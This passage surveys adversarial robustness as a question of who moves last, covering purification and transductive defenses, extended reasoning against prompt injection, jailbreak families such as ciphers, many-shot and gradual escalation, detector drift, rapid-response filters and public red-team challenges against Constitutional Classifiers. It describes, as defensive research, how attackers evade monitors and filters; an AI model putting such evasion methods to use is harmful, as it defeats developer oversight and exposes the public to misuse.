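Write *r*(*x*) for the purified version of an image *x*, and θ(*x*) for the parameters of a model that has adapted to *x*. The whole defense is then a single function *F*:

$$F(x)=f_{\theta}\big(r(x)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad F(x)=f_{\theta(x)}(x)$$

Like an ordinary classifier, *F* takes an image and returns a label. The designer fixed *F* before the attack, and an attacker who knows *F* can run it on any number of trial images before sending one. The attacker faces the same problem as in the adversarial risk formula, with *F* in place of the classifier.

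The defender's computation runs after the attacker's, but it follows a procedure the defender had already chosen. That choice is a commitment, so the attacker is still the follower.

In the two-filter game, a provider could try to move last by deciding which type each message is and running the matching filter. This would stop all the spam if the provider could always recognize the type. But a spammer who can test drafts will look for a type 2 message that the sorting program mistakes for type 1. The sorting program and the two filters together form one larger filter, which the spammer can study like any other.

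The defender also has less information than a true second mover would. A purifier receives the altered image but not the original or the attacker's change, so it can't distinguish between two originals that the attacker has altered into the same image.

Purification can still work even though it is a first move, since adjusting to the input might be a practical way to build a more robust *F*. Croce and colleagues still consider the idea promising, partly because it might increase the attacker's computation even more than the defender's. But a designer can't claim robustness merely because the adjustment happens after the attack.

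To move last, the defender needs to use something the attacker can't predict when choosing the input, such as private randomness, other users' data, or information that arrives later. For example, a bank that holds a suspicious payment for a day may hear from other customers about the same scam. The scammer can simulate the bank's software but can't predict those reports.

Randomness helps a defense to the extent that it changes which attacks work. ADP's noise was private, but Croce and colleagues built attacks that worked on average over 200 draws of it, and these cut ADP's accuracy to half the reported figure. Natural supervision kept 58.4 percent accuracy with private random draws and 56.4 percent with fixed draws, so the randomness added about two points.

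### Learning from a batch of inputs

A defender can use other people's data by collecting a batch of inputs and adjusting to the whole batch before labeling any of them. This is a form of transductive learning, in which a program learns from the particular unlabeled inputs it has to classify. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved that this approach can work even if the attacker can replace inputs with anything, provided the defender can decline to label some inputs.

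In their model, the defender first trains a classifier *h* on *n* labeled examples. The attacker then receives *n* ordinary test inputs and replaces as many as they like, knowing *h*, the training data and the defender's algorithm. Finally, the defender examines the resulting batch and chooses which inputs to reject. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the defender mislabels at most a share ε of the batch, and the rule for rejecting inputs would exclude at most a share ε of the original test inputs, where

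$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}\log_2 2n}\;+\;\frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Here *v* is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers. It measures how flexible the set is by the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way.

The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another classifier in the set that agrees with *h* on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. It rejects the inputs on which they disagree and repeats the search until no remaining classifier disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the batch. The proof assumes that the set contains a classifier that is always correct, which agrees with *h* on the training examples because *h* makes no errors there. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the inputs it still labels, the correct classifier would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped.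 Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it seldom rejects ordinary inputs from the same source.

Rejectron is deterministic, so the attacker can work out in advance which inputs it will reject. The guarantee still holds because it covers every batch the attacker could send. It relies on a good rule and the option to abstain, so the defender doesn't need to be unpredictable. Seeing the batch still matters when an attacker finds one input that *h* gets wrong and keeps sending it, because the copies stand out as a cluster on which another plausible classifier would disagree with *h*. According to *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that guarantees of this kind require unlabeled test inputs.

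Under this guarantee, if an attacker replaces 30 percent of the inputs, the classifier may reject all of those. That is acceptable for a spam filter but not for a system that has to recognize stop signs. The bound also requires a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 10, it allows an error rate of 17 percent for 10,000 examples and 2 percent for a million. Large neural networks have such high VC dimensions that the bound is useless with realistic amounts of data.

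Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, tested a variant of Rejectron with a neural network that classifies traffic signs. The variant worked against one common attack, but it failed to reject nearly imperceptible changes produced by another, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set that the researchers had altered harmlessly, for example by brightening them slightly.

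Chen and colleagues also tested defenses that adapt a neural network to incoming images but offer no such guarantee. An attacker can't directly use the gradients of a model that doesn't exist yet, so they imitated the defender. They attacked the current model, ran the defense's learning procedure on the altered images to get a new model, and looked for image changes that fooled every model produced so far, repeating this several times. The table's middle columns give accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack aimed at a static model and under the most damaging attack they tried.

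| Defense | AutoAttack on a static model | Most damaging attack | Static model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMC, ordinary model | 94.2% | 8.0% | 0% |
| RMC, adversarially trained model | 77.9% | 39.6% | 44.3% |
| DENT, best of seven models | 64.4% | 59.3% | 58.0% |
| DANN | 66.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Retraining with fresh randomness | 72.1% | 54.1% | 45.3% |

RMC finds the training images most similar to each new input and trains the model further on them. DENT adjusts some parameters to make the model's outputs more decisive, and DANN trains a new model on the labeled training images together with the unlabeled attacked ones. DENT's designers reported gains of more than 20 points over adversarial training, but the real gain was under three points, and even that assumed batches arrived in their natural order. An attacker who could pool inputs and choose their order broke DENT completely.

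The last row is the exception. The defender waits for the attack, then adversarially trains a new model from scratch with new random numbers. The attacker knew the method and practiced on ten models trained the same way, but many of the altered images failed to fool the defender's new model. This gained 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST. The gain probably comes from the private randomness rather than anything in the batch, so a defender might do almost as well by training several models in advance and secretly choosing one. That would certainly be more practical, since few services have the compute to train a model for every batch. An attacker who practiced on more than ten models might also reduce the gain.

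### Longer reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them write more of it. This reasoning also happens after the attack arrives and needs no advance knowledge of it. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning protects two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini.

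Longer reasoning helped most when the rules were clear. In some tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which the attacker tried to change the answer. In others, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell toward zero as the model reasoned longer. But when an attacking program could rephrase requests for harmful information, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. It often did so by removing any sign of bad intent. An answer might then not break the model's policy at all, and more reasoning can't settle what an unclear policy should forbid.

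Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6, still a small number, at the highest. The three middle levels differed little from one another.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in open models. When they raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text), the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to 75 percent. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. However, the attack was static, and the model had instructions to ignore any injected ones.

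The benefit of longer reasoning can reverse if the attacker can see the reasoning. Wu and colleagues also counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained what the attacker wanted, regardless of the final answer. By that measure, one model's robustness to injections fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent as its reasoning grew longer. This matters a great deal if the attacker wants a secret, which leaks as soon as it appears in the visible reasoning, but less if the attacker needs the model to take an action.

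Reasoning may do little to help models handle harmful requests, because the outcome is mostly settled before reasoning starts. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with 76 to 88 percent accuracy, counting refusals and answers equally. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. Three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth became less willing to answer either, so none got better at telling the two apart.

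Prompt injections seem to be different. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in whether an agent obeys an injection is already fixed when the agent reads it. Turning reasoning on lowered that share by 24 percentage points (uncertainty range 9 to 46). This leaves reasoning more room to change the outcome, which fits the larger gains Zaremba and Wu and their colleagues found for injections.

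Attackers can also influence the reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less and so made it easier to attack. They also found that, at all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases, and some of that reasoning went in circles. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) showed that attackers can weaken a model's tendency to refuse by getting it to reason at length about something harmless. A developer can monitor for unusually short or long reasoning, but the monitor then becomes another part of the fixed procedure that the attacker can test.

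Tests with adaptive attackers show smaller and less consistent gains. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic compared three models with and without extended reasoning, using attackers that refined their prompt injections over repeated attempts. The table shows how the attack success rate changed with extended reasoning turned on and no other safeguards in place. When attackers had multiple attempts, the attack counted as a success if any attempt worked.

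| Task and number of attempts | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 | 87.5% → 70.0% | 17.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Computer use, 1 | 19.0% → 41.8% | 35.4% → 28.0% | 20.0% → 17.8% |
| Computer use, 200 | 92.9% → 92.9% | 85.7% → 78.6% | 85.7% → 78.6% |
| Web browsing, 10 | 49.4% → 54.2% | 16.2% → 18.8% | 2.8% → 2.1% |

Reasoning helped in coding, where there was room for improvement, but in computer use it doubled the success rate of single attacks on Sonnet 4.5. The computer-use percentages for 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so Anthropic may have tested 14 goals. If so, the apparent gain for each of the two Opus models is one goal.

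Robustness varies much more between models than it does with and without reasoning. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, gives single-attempt success rates in computer use of 0.43 percent with extended reasoning and 0.39 percent without it. Extended reasoning therefore does not explain why that model was some 40 times harder to attack than Opus 4.6. This is consistent with a hypothesis in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, although a model that resists nearly every attack has little left to gain. Reasoning models without robustness training do badly against a determined attacker. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), an attacking model trained separately against each of five targets succeeded nearly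 100 percent of the time when the target had no dedicated defense.

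## Repeated play and the speed of updating

An email provider and the spammers who test its filter can keep responding to each other for years without either making a final move. Who has the advantage then depends largely on how quickly each side can change.

### Why the slower side leads

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) showed how the speed of updating determines the order of play. In the paper, a decision-maker such as the email provider runs a model with parameters θ. The people it judges, here the spammers, choose what to send, and μ summarizes their choices. The provider's loss is *L*(μ, θ) and the spammers' loss is *R*(μ, θ). Neither side knows the other's loss function, so both must learn as they go. As before, a proactive decision-maker updates more slowly than the people it judges, and a reactive one updates faster.

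Time passes in epochs. Each epoch starts with one update by the slower side, followed by τ updates by the faster side. In one of their examples, the provider retrains its filter every couple of hours and spammers change their messages once a week, so an epoch is a week and τ is about 84. Suppose the spammers choose new messages on Monday. After some rounds of retraining, the provider is running the best filter against those messages, θ_BR(μ). The number of clicks the spammers get that week depends mostly on this filter and very little on the one they saw on Monday. They therefore do best to choose the μ that minimizes

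$$R\big(\mu,\;\theta_{BR}(\mu)\big)$$

If a provider leaves its spam filter θ in place for months, spammers have time to find their best response, μ_BR(θ), so the provider has to choose the θ that minimizes its loss, *L*(μ_BR(θ), θ). This is the leader's problem in a Stackelberg game. The slower side leads because its choice stands long enough for the other side to find the best response to it.

The main theorem is that play converges to the Stackelberg equilibrium led by the decision-maker if the decision-maker is proactive, and to the one led by the people being judged if the decision-maker is reactive. The speeds must differ enough for the faster side to settle on its best response within each epoch. The people being judged must also be no-regret learners, meaning that their average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. For a proactive decision-maker, the proof also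 assumes that the loss after people respond is a convex function of θ, so that a search by small steps can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one.

The theorem treats the time before the faster side responds as negligible. The provider's two-hour retraining interval is only about 1 percent of a week, but a spammer who sends the whole week's mailing in the first hour finishes before the provider retrains. That spammer moves last on the mailing even though the provider updates 84 times as often.

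### Which side gains from speed

Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides may prefer the decision-maker to move second. Their linear regression example, reduced here to a single feature, shows why. A program predicts an outcome from the feature, whose true weight is β, and people who want a high prediction can shift the feature by up to *B* standard deviations. If everyone shifts it by *m*, the program's best response is to lower the weight to β/(1 + *m*²), because a larger weight would turn the shift into a larger error. People then gain *m*β/(1 + *m*²), which is greatest at *m* = 1. People who move first will therefore stop at 1 even if they could go to 2, because a larger shift would make the program lower the weight too much.

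With *B* = 2, both sides do better when people lead. People gain 0.5β if they lead and 0.4β if the program leads. The program's loss, beyond the noise that no program could remove, is 0.25β² if people lead and 0.4β² if the program does.

The same can happen in logistic regression, a standard method for sorting items into two classes. Here only people in the unwanted class, such as spammers, alter their features. Zrnic and colleagues proved that neither side does worse when these people lead. In simulations with *B* = 2, where 10 or 50 percent of the items belonged to the favored class, both sides did strictly better when these people led. The order made no difference at 90 percent, or with *B* = 1.

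These people want a high score, and the program's errors are only a side effect, so some restraint benefits everyone. An attacker who wants to cause harm gains from the errors. If that makes the game zero-sum, moving second never hurts either side, so the attacker and defender can't both strictly prefer the same order. Such an attacker would also have no reason to hold back. Spammers probably fall in between, since they want clicks and don't care about the provider's error rate.

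Each side may change how fast it updates in order to lead or follow. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides prefer to lead, each may slow down and wait for the other, possibly until they stop interacting at all. When the attacker wants to cause harm, both sides would rather follow, so they are more likely to race to update faster.

Faster updating can also hurt the side that does it. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models populations of banks and loan applicants who gradually switch to whatever has been working better than average. Moderate banks accept unqualified applicants who fake their data. Strict banks reject them, but also reject qualified applicants who haven't made an extra effort. With some settings, the banks could end up either all strict, earning an average of 17 per applicant, or all moderate, earning 9.5. The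 moderate outcome followed from 30 percent of starting points when banks and applicants adapted at the same speed, and from 52 percent when banks adapted five times as fast.

Couto and colleagues suggest that this differs from the earlier findings because they modeled many institutions instead of one. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation. A bank that commits to being strict gives qualified applicants a reason to make the effort, while a bank that adapts quickly relaxes its standards before applicants make that effort. The faster side still becomes the follower, but banks in this game would rather lead.

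### Learning from past attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) showed that, under certain conditions, a reactive defender, who only learns from past attacks, does nearly as well as what the paper calls a "proactive" defender, who plans for attacks with full knowledge of the system and commits to one fixed defense. Many security experts have considered reactive defense weak because it doesn't involve predicting attacks.

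In their game, a company divides a security budget *B* among the steps an attacker could take, such as breaking into a web server or getting from there to a customer database. An attack is a path of these steps. Using step *e* costs the attacker *d*(*e*)/*w*(*e*), where *d*(*e*) is what the company spends on defending that step and *w*(*e*) measures how hard it is to defend. The attacker's profit is the value of everything the path reaches, minus the cost of its steps.

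In each round, the company divides its budget, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the company then learns which path it was. The attacker therefore moves last in every round. At the start, the company doesn't know which steps are possible or what the attacker values.

The company follows a simple learning rule. If attackers have used step *e* in *n*(*e*) attacks so far, the company gives it a share of the budget proportional to

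$$\beta^{-n(e)/w(e)}$$

where β, a number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with the regression weight above, controls how strongly the company reacts. Each attack multiplies the weight of the steps it used, by a larger factor for steps that are easier to defend. If β is close to 0, nearly the whole budget goes to the most attacked step. If it is close to 1, the budget hardly moves. The company raises β over time, so a single attack matters less as evidence accumulates.

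Let *a*ₜ be the attack in round *t*, *d*ₜ the company's division of the budget in that round, and *d** any fixed division. After *T* rounds with |*E*| possible steps, the rule guarantees that

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d_t)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{profit}(a_t,d^{*})\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln|E|}{2T}}+\frac{B\,(\ln|E|+\bar{v})}{T}$$

where *v̄* is the average of 1/*w*(*e*) over all steps. The left side is the company's average regret, the extra profit that attackers made because the company had to learn. With 100 steps that each have *w* = 1, the regret is at most 21 percent of the budget per attack after 100 attacks and 1.6 percent after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of attacks, including irrational ones.

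Learning can even beat planning if the planner misjudges what attackers want. Suppose only one of ten equally exposed servers holds anything valuable and the planner doesn't know which. A planner who splits the budget evenly puts a tenth of it on the valuable one, whereas the learning rule moves money there as attacks come in.

The result holds only if the company sees every attack, can move its budget freely, and can survive any single attack. It also assumes that spending makes attacks gradually more expensive instead of blocking them outright. Barth and colleagues deliberately left out the contest over individual patches because they were modeling a manager who divides up a budget. Training a model to refuse a particular jailbreak is closer to a patch, so the bound doesn't directly apply to it.

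### What regret leaves out

The bound compares two defenses against the same list of attacks, but attackers who faced a different defense might have attacked differently. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that ordinary regret is therefore an inadequate measure when the adversary adapts. They define policy regret, which compares the learner's result with the result it would have had if it had played differently all along and the adversary had responded to that play. They prove that no learner who sees only the result of the action it took can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory, but that some can if the adversary's memory is limited.

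The bound of Barth and colleagues still limits what attackers who adapt can earn. Against *d**, the fixed defense that best withstands a fully informed attacker, no list of attacks can earn more on average than the single best attack. By the bound, attackers can't average much more than that against the learning company either. But the bound can't rule out that some other defense would have discouraged the actual attackers and left them with far less.

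The same problem arises when a defender tests a policy on past attacks. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models attackers who consider how defenders decide what to patch, then choose which software flaws to develop attacks for. Replaying old attacks leaves out this response, so it can make the wrong patching rule look best.

An attacker can also study the learning rule itself. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, a player who repeatedly faces a no-regret learner can get nearly the payoff of a Stackelberg leader. If the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, that is the most the player can get. In some other games, the player can get more against multiplicative weights, the type of rule Barth and colleagues use. But *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a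 player who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't be sure of getting even the leader's payoff against every no-regret learner.

### Moves that nobody sees

Someone who has stolen a password, or found a private way past a model's refusals, has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the defender doesn't know that a response is needed. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such cases as a game in which two players compete to control a resource such as a password, a cryptographic key or a server. Either player can take control at any time, but neither sees the other's moves. A player learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's score is the share of time in control minus a fixed penalty for each move.

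Suppose the defender resets a password every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 30 days, each starting on a random day. The attacker strikes in a third of the defender's 10-day intervals and then holds the password for half of the interval on average, so the attacker is in control one-sixth of the time. In general, if the defender moves α₀ times a day and the attacker α₁ times, the defender's share of control is

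$$1-\frac{\alpha_1}{2\alpha_0}\;\;\text{if }\alpha_0\ge\alpha_1,\qquad \frac{\alpha_0}{2\alpha_1}\;\;\text{if }\alpha_0\le\alpha_1$$

If they move equally often, each has control half of the time.

How often each side should move depends on the burden of moving. Suppose a move is as bad for the defender as losing one day of control, and as bad for the attacker as losing a day and a half. In equilibrium, the defender moves every 3 days and the attacker every 4.5 days. The defender has control two-thirds of the time, and the attacker's gains from control only offset the burden of moving. If the defender moves any more often, the attacker does best to give up. If the attacker can learn when the defender last moved, the defender has to move more often than every 1.5 days to make the attacker give up.

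A regular schedule is dangerous against an attacker who can learn it. If a company resets passwords every 90 days, an attacker can steal one just after each reset and keep it for nearly the whole period. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, call this "total loss of control" and recommend randomizing the intervals. If the defender draws them from an exponential distribution, the time since the last reset doesn't help predict the next one, and the attacker can do no better than strike at regular intervals. If a move costs both sides the same, the defender's score is then about 0.13 out of 1. It rises to 0.75 if a move costs the attacker four times as much as it costs the defender.

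Bowers and colleagues also recommend making the defender's moves easy to carry out and watching for signs of an attack. Watching is probably even more important for AI systems than for passwords, because resetting a password locks out a thief even if the owner never knew about the theft, but retraining a model may not remove a bypass that the developer hasn't heard of. An undetected intruder can also extend their access. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) models an attacker who may take several steps through a network between one defensive operation and the next.

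### How long a system stays open

A simple invented model puts the two sides' speeds together. Attackers take *F* hours to find a working bypass and start using it at once. The developer takes *D* hours to notice and fix it, so *D* is the exposure window. The attackers then start looking for another bypass. Each cycle lasts *F* + *D* hours, and the system is open for *D* of them:

$$\text{share of time open}=\frac{D}{F+D}$$

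| Hours to find a bypass (*F*) | Hours to fix it (*D*) | Share of time open |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 40 | 1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 24 | 86% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |

The same formula works with averages if the times vary. A 24-hour cycle is realistic, since *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a developer who patches once a day.

The share of time a system is open depends only on the ratio of *F* to *D*. If AI agents let attackers find bypasses ten times faster, the developer has to fix them ten times faster to keep that share the same. To keep a system open no more than 5 percent of the time, a developer has about 2 hours for each fix when *F* is 40 hours and about 13 minutes when *F* is 4 hours.

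*D* ends when the fix reaches users, which may be long after the developer has written it. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked security fixes from the Linux kernel to Android phones and found that most of the delay occurred between Android's shared version of the kernel and Google's Pixel phones. Attackers can also use a published fix to work out where the flaw is. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research showing that attacks become more frequent for a while after a flaw or its patch becomes public.

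Attackers may not wait for a fix before resuming their search. If they keep looking while one bypass still works and save what they find, they will have a new bypass every 40 hours and can use each for 24 hours. The system is then open 60 percent of the time instead of 37.5 percent. If they find bypasses faster than the developer fixes them, the system stays open all the time.

The model's most optimistic assumption is that the developer notices every bypass. If the developer takes 30 days to notice one and another day to fix it, a system with *F* = 40 is open 95 percent of the time. If the developer never notices the bypass, the system stays open indefinitely, however quickly the developer could have fixed it.

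Several attackers make things worse for the defender. Suppose five groups work independently, each finds its own bypasses, and fixing one group's bypass doesn't affect the others. With *F* = 40 and *D* = 24, at least one group has a way in 90 percent of the time. With *D* = 1, this falls to 12 percent. Barth and colleagues could treat many attackers as one attacker who randomizes only because they measured average profit, not whether at least one attacker can get in.

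Fast updates also give attackers a way to influence the defense. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who logged off together so that the pricing program would detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on. Spammers could mark ordinary messages as spam until the provider's filter starts blocking legitimate mail, or feed it misleading examples so that it lets a later mailing through. Such tricks work quickly against a developer who retrains every hour on unchecked reports. Checking the reports takes time and so lengthens *D*.

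### Harms that need only one success

The share of time a bypass is open is a long-run rate, so it is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who needs to succeed only once. With *F* = 40, someone trying to steal a single secret gets it after about 40 hours of searching, whether the developer takes an hour or a day to fix the bypass. Retraining afterward protects other secrets, but the attacker moved last on the stolen one.

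Regret bounds have the same limitation because they average over many rounds. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that learning from attacks is a poor defense against catastrophic ones, because there is no "next round" in which to use the lesson. Defenses against such attacks have to be working before the first one happens.

Fixing bypasses quickly can still help if the attacker needs prolonged access. Suppose an attacker needs ten hours of a model's help with a dangerous project, can pick up where they left off, and takes about 40 hours to find each bypass. If the developer takes 24 hours to fix a bypass, the attacker needs only one. If the developer takes one hour, the attacker needs ten, which take about 400 hours to find. The developer also gets ten chances to notice the attacker and close the account. But if a single answer is enough to cause the harm, the faster fix doesn't help.

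## Hosted AI systems that can be patched

Most people who use a leading AI model send their requests to a company that runs the model on its own computers, so they never have a copy of it. The company can retrain the model or add a filter at any time, and users get the new version with their next message. An attacker can't keep the old version, so a jailbreak that worked in the morning may fail in the afternoon. But the company moves last only if it notices the jailbreak and finishes a fix before the attacker does any harm.

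### From one bypass to the next

The table follows a jailbreak from its discovery to the attacker's next attempt.

| Step | Attacker's options | Company's options |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Send trial prompts, perhaps from many accounts | Limit queries and close suspicious accounts |
| Detection | Use the jailbreak sparingly and disguise the answers | Review past conversations and pay outsiders to report jailbreaks |
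| Diagnosis | Keep using the jailbreak | Work out which other prompts the same trick would get through |
| Fix | Keep using the jailbreak and look for a spare | Retrain a filter or the model, and check that it still accepts harmless requests |
| Deployment | Notice that the jailbreak has stopped working | Switch all users to the new version |
| Next variant | Test changes against the new version | Watch for similar prompts |

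Noticing a jailbreak can take up most of the exposure window. Suppose a company takes ten days to notice a jailbreak, two hours to diagnose it, six hours to retrain a filter and four hours to deploy it. Retraining the filter instantly would shorten the window from 252 hours to 246, while noticing the jailbreak after one day would shorten it to 36.

How much a fix covers depends on how the company diagnoses the attack. A company can block one exact prompt within minutes, but an attacker can get around the block by changing a few words. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly because companies patch the ones that circulate widely, so they rebuilt the underlying techniques in new wording. They found hundreds of combinations that worked on two of the four leading models they compared.

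*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so a deployed model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. A company can retrain a separate filter much more often, which makes filters the natural place for a quick fix.

### Rapid response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating this cycle as a defense. A company would watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of looking for a fixed defense that resists every jailbreak. The proposal was partly a response to the failure of Circuit Breakers, one of the best fixed defenses, which attackers had publicly broken within hours of its release.

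They built a benchmark from six families of attack. In one, a second language model rewrites a prompt until the target complies. Another hides the request inside a writing or coding task, and a third asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. The fourth fills the prompt with examples of a model complying, the fifth leads a conversation gradually toward a forbidden topic, and the sixth puts the request into a cipher. Each family also has a variant that the defender never studies, such as Morse code for the cipher family.

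Peng and colleagues compared five ways of updating three defended systems. In each system, a separate model called Llama Guard 2 screened prompts for GPT-4o or one of two small open models. All five methods start by having a language model imitate the observed jailbreaks, making 1,000 attempts per family with different harmful requests. The best method retrained Llama Guard on the imitations together with ordinary prompts. After one example from each family, attacks of the same kinds succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and the unseen variants less than 1/15 as often. The system refused harmless requests only slightly more often.

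A cheaper method had a language model write text patterns for the filter to match. It also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but it lost much more of its effect on the variants. For the retrained filter, the number of imitations mattered far more than the quality of the model that wrote them, so a company could improve its response mostly by spending more on computing.

These results depend on the company finding out about successful jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognize a harmful answer afterward, though not while the model is writing it. That leaves time for slow methods such as human review, but the first attackers still get their answers. If an attacker disguises the answers well enough to fool the reviewers, the company never responds. The benchmark includes example jailbreaks for the defender, so it measures how well a company can generalize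 from a detected jailbreak, not how often it would detect one.

No one searched for a way around the retrained filter, either. The variants imitate an attacker's next move, but Peng and colleagues chose them without using the filter's responses. A 15-fold reduction may also be too small to stop an attacker who can keep retrying.

### How detectors age

A filter that nobody updates gets worse even if no attacker studies it. Piet and colleagues showed this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real chatbot conversations. Many of the jailbreaks came from a website where people posted them and voted on which worked, and Piet and colleagues sampled these in proportion to their votes at the time.

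A detector trained on the first month initially missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks, and 5.5 percent nine months later. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector every week on its own past judgments, with no human labels after the first month. This lowered the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4 percent to 0.3 percent, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. Having people label all the earlier data each week did no better.

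Training a detector on its own judgments works because most new jailbreaks resemble recent ones. The detector flags a slightly altered version, and training on that example helps it detect the next alteration. The method fails on a completely new kind of jailbreak, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that wrong label.

Piet and colleagues built a second tool for new kinds of jailbreak. It separates the trick in a suspicious prompt from the harmful question and tries the trick on other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the prompt contains a working jailbreak. With both tools set to flag 1 percent of harmless requests, the second tool missed 4.1 percent of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for the retrained detector. But the second tool found some attacks that the retrained detector missed, including strings of text produced by optimization programs.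 Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, which would supply some of the detection that Peng and colleagues assumed.

The study covers single-message jailbreaks that people wrote and shared, and it assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. The worsening from 0.2 to 5.5 percent therefore reflects ordinary changes in which jailbreaks were popular. Attackers who tested their prompts against the detector could presumably make it less effective much faster. Public jailbreaks are also the easiest for a company to learn about, and those that people keep private add nothing to the defender's training data.

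### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed record of one hosted defense over several rounds of attack and repair. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes classifiers trained from a "constitution," a plain-language list of what to allow and what to block. For example, the list allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into training examples, so the company can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples. One classifier screens the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it. The system stops the answer if the score gets too high.

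The goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. Sharma and colleagues argue that someone without training would need help with many steps of a weapons project and couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. If such a person could get a full answer 60 percent of the time, and any failure ended the project, a ten-step project would succeed 0.6 percent of the time. The real protection is probably weaker, because people can retry a question or find a missing step elsewhere.

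In the first test, about 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The prize for a universal jailbreak was up to $15,000. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of relevant details. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five.

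The system in that test was a prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, so no company could have sold access to it. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block chemical weapons information. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 percent. It blocked more than 95 percent of a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. The 3,000 hours of testing apply to the prototype and the 0.38 points to the practical version, though people sometimes quote the two figures together. Human attackers had not yet tested the practical version.

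Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public challenge to its defense in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past the defense on eight questions about chemical weapons. It held for five days, but in the last two, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case.

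Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge so that participants could find the weaknesses of one particular version, which meant that the participants moved last. They also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic argues that in practice it could have updated the classifiers and investigated users who kept setting them off. That is plausible, but the challenge didn't test how much longer an updated system would have lasted.

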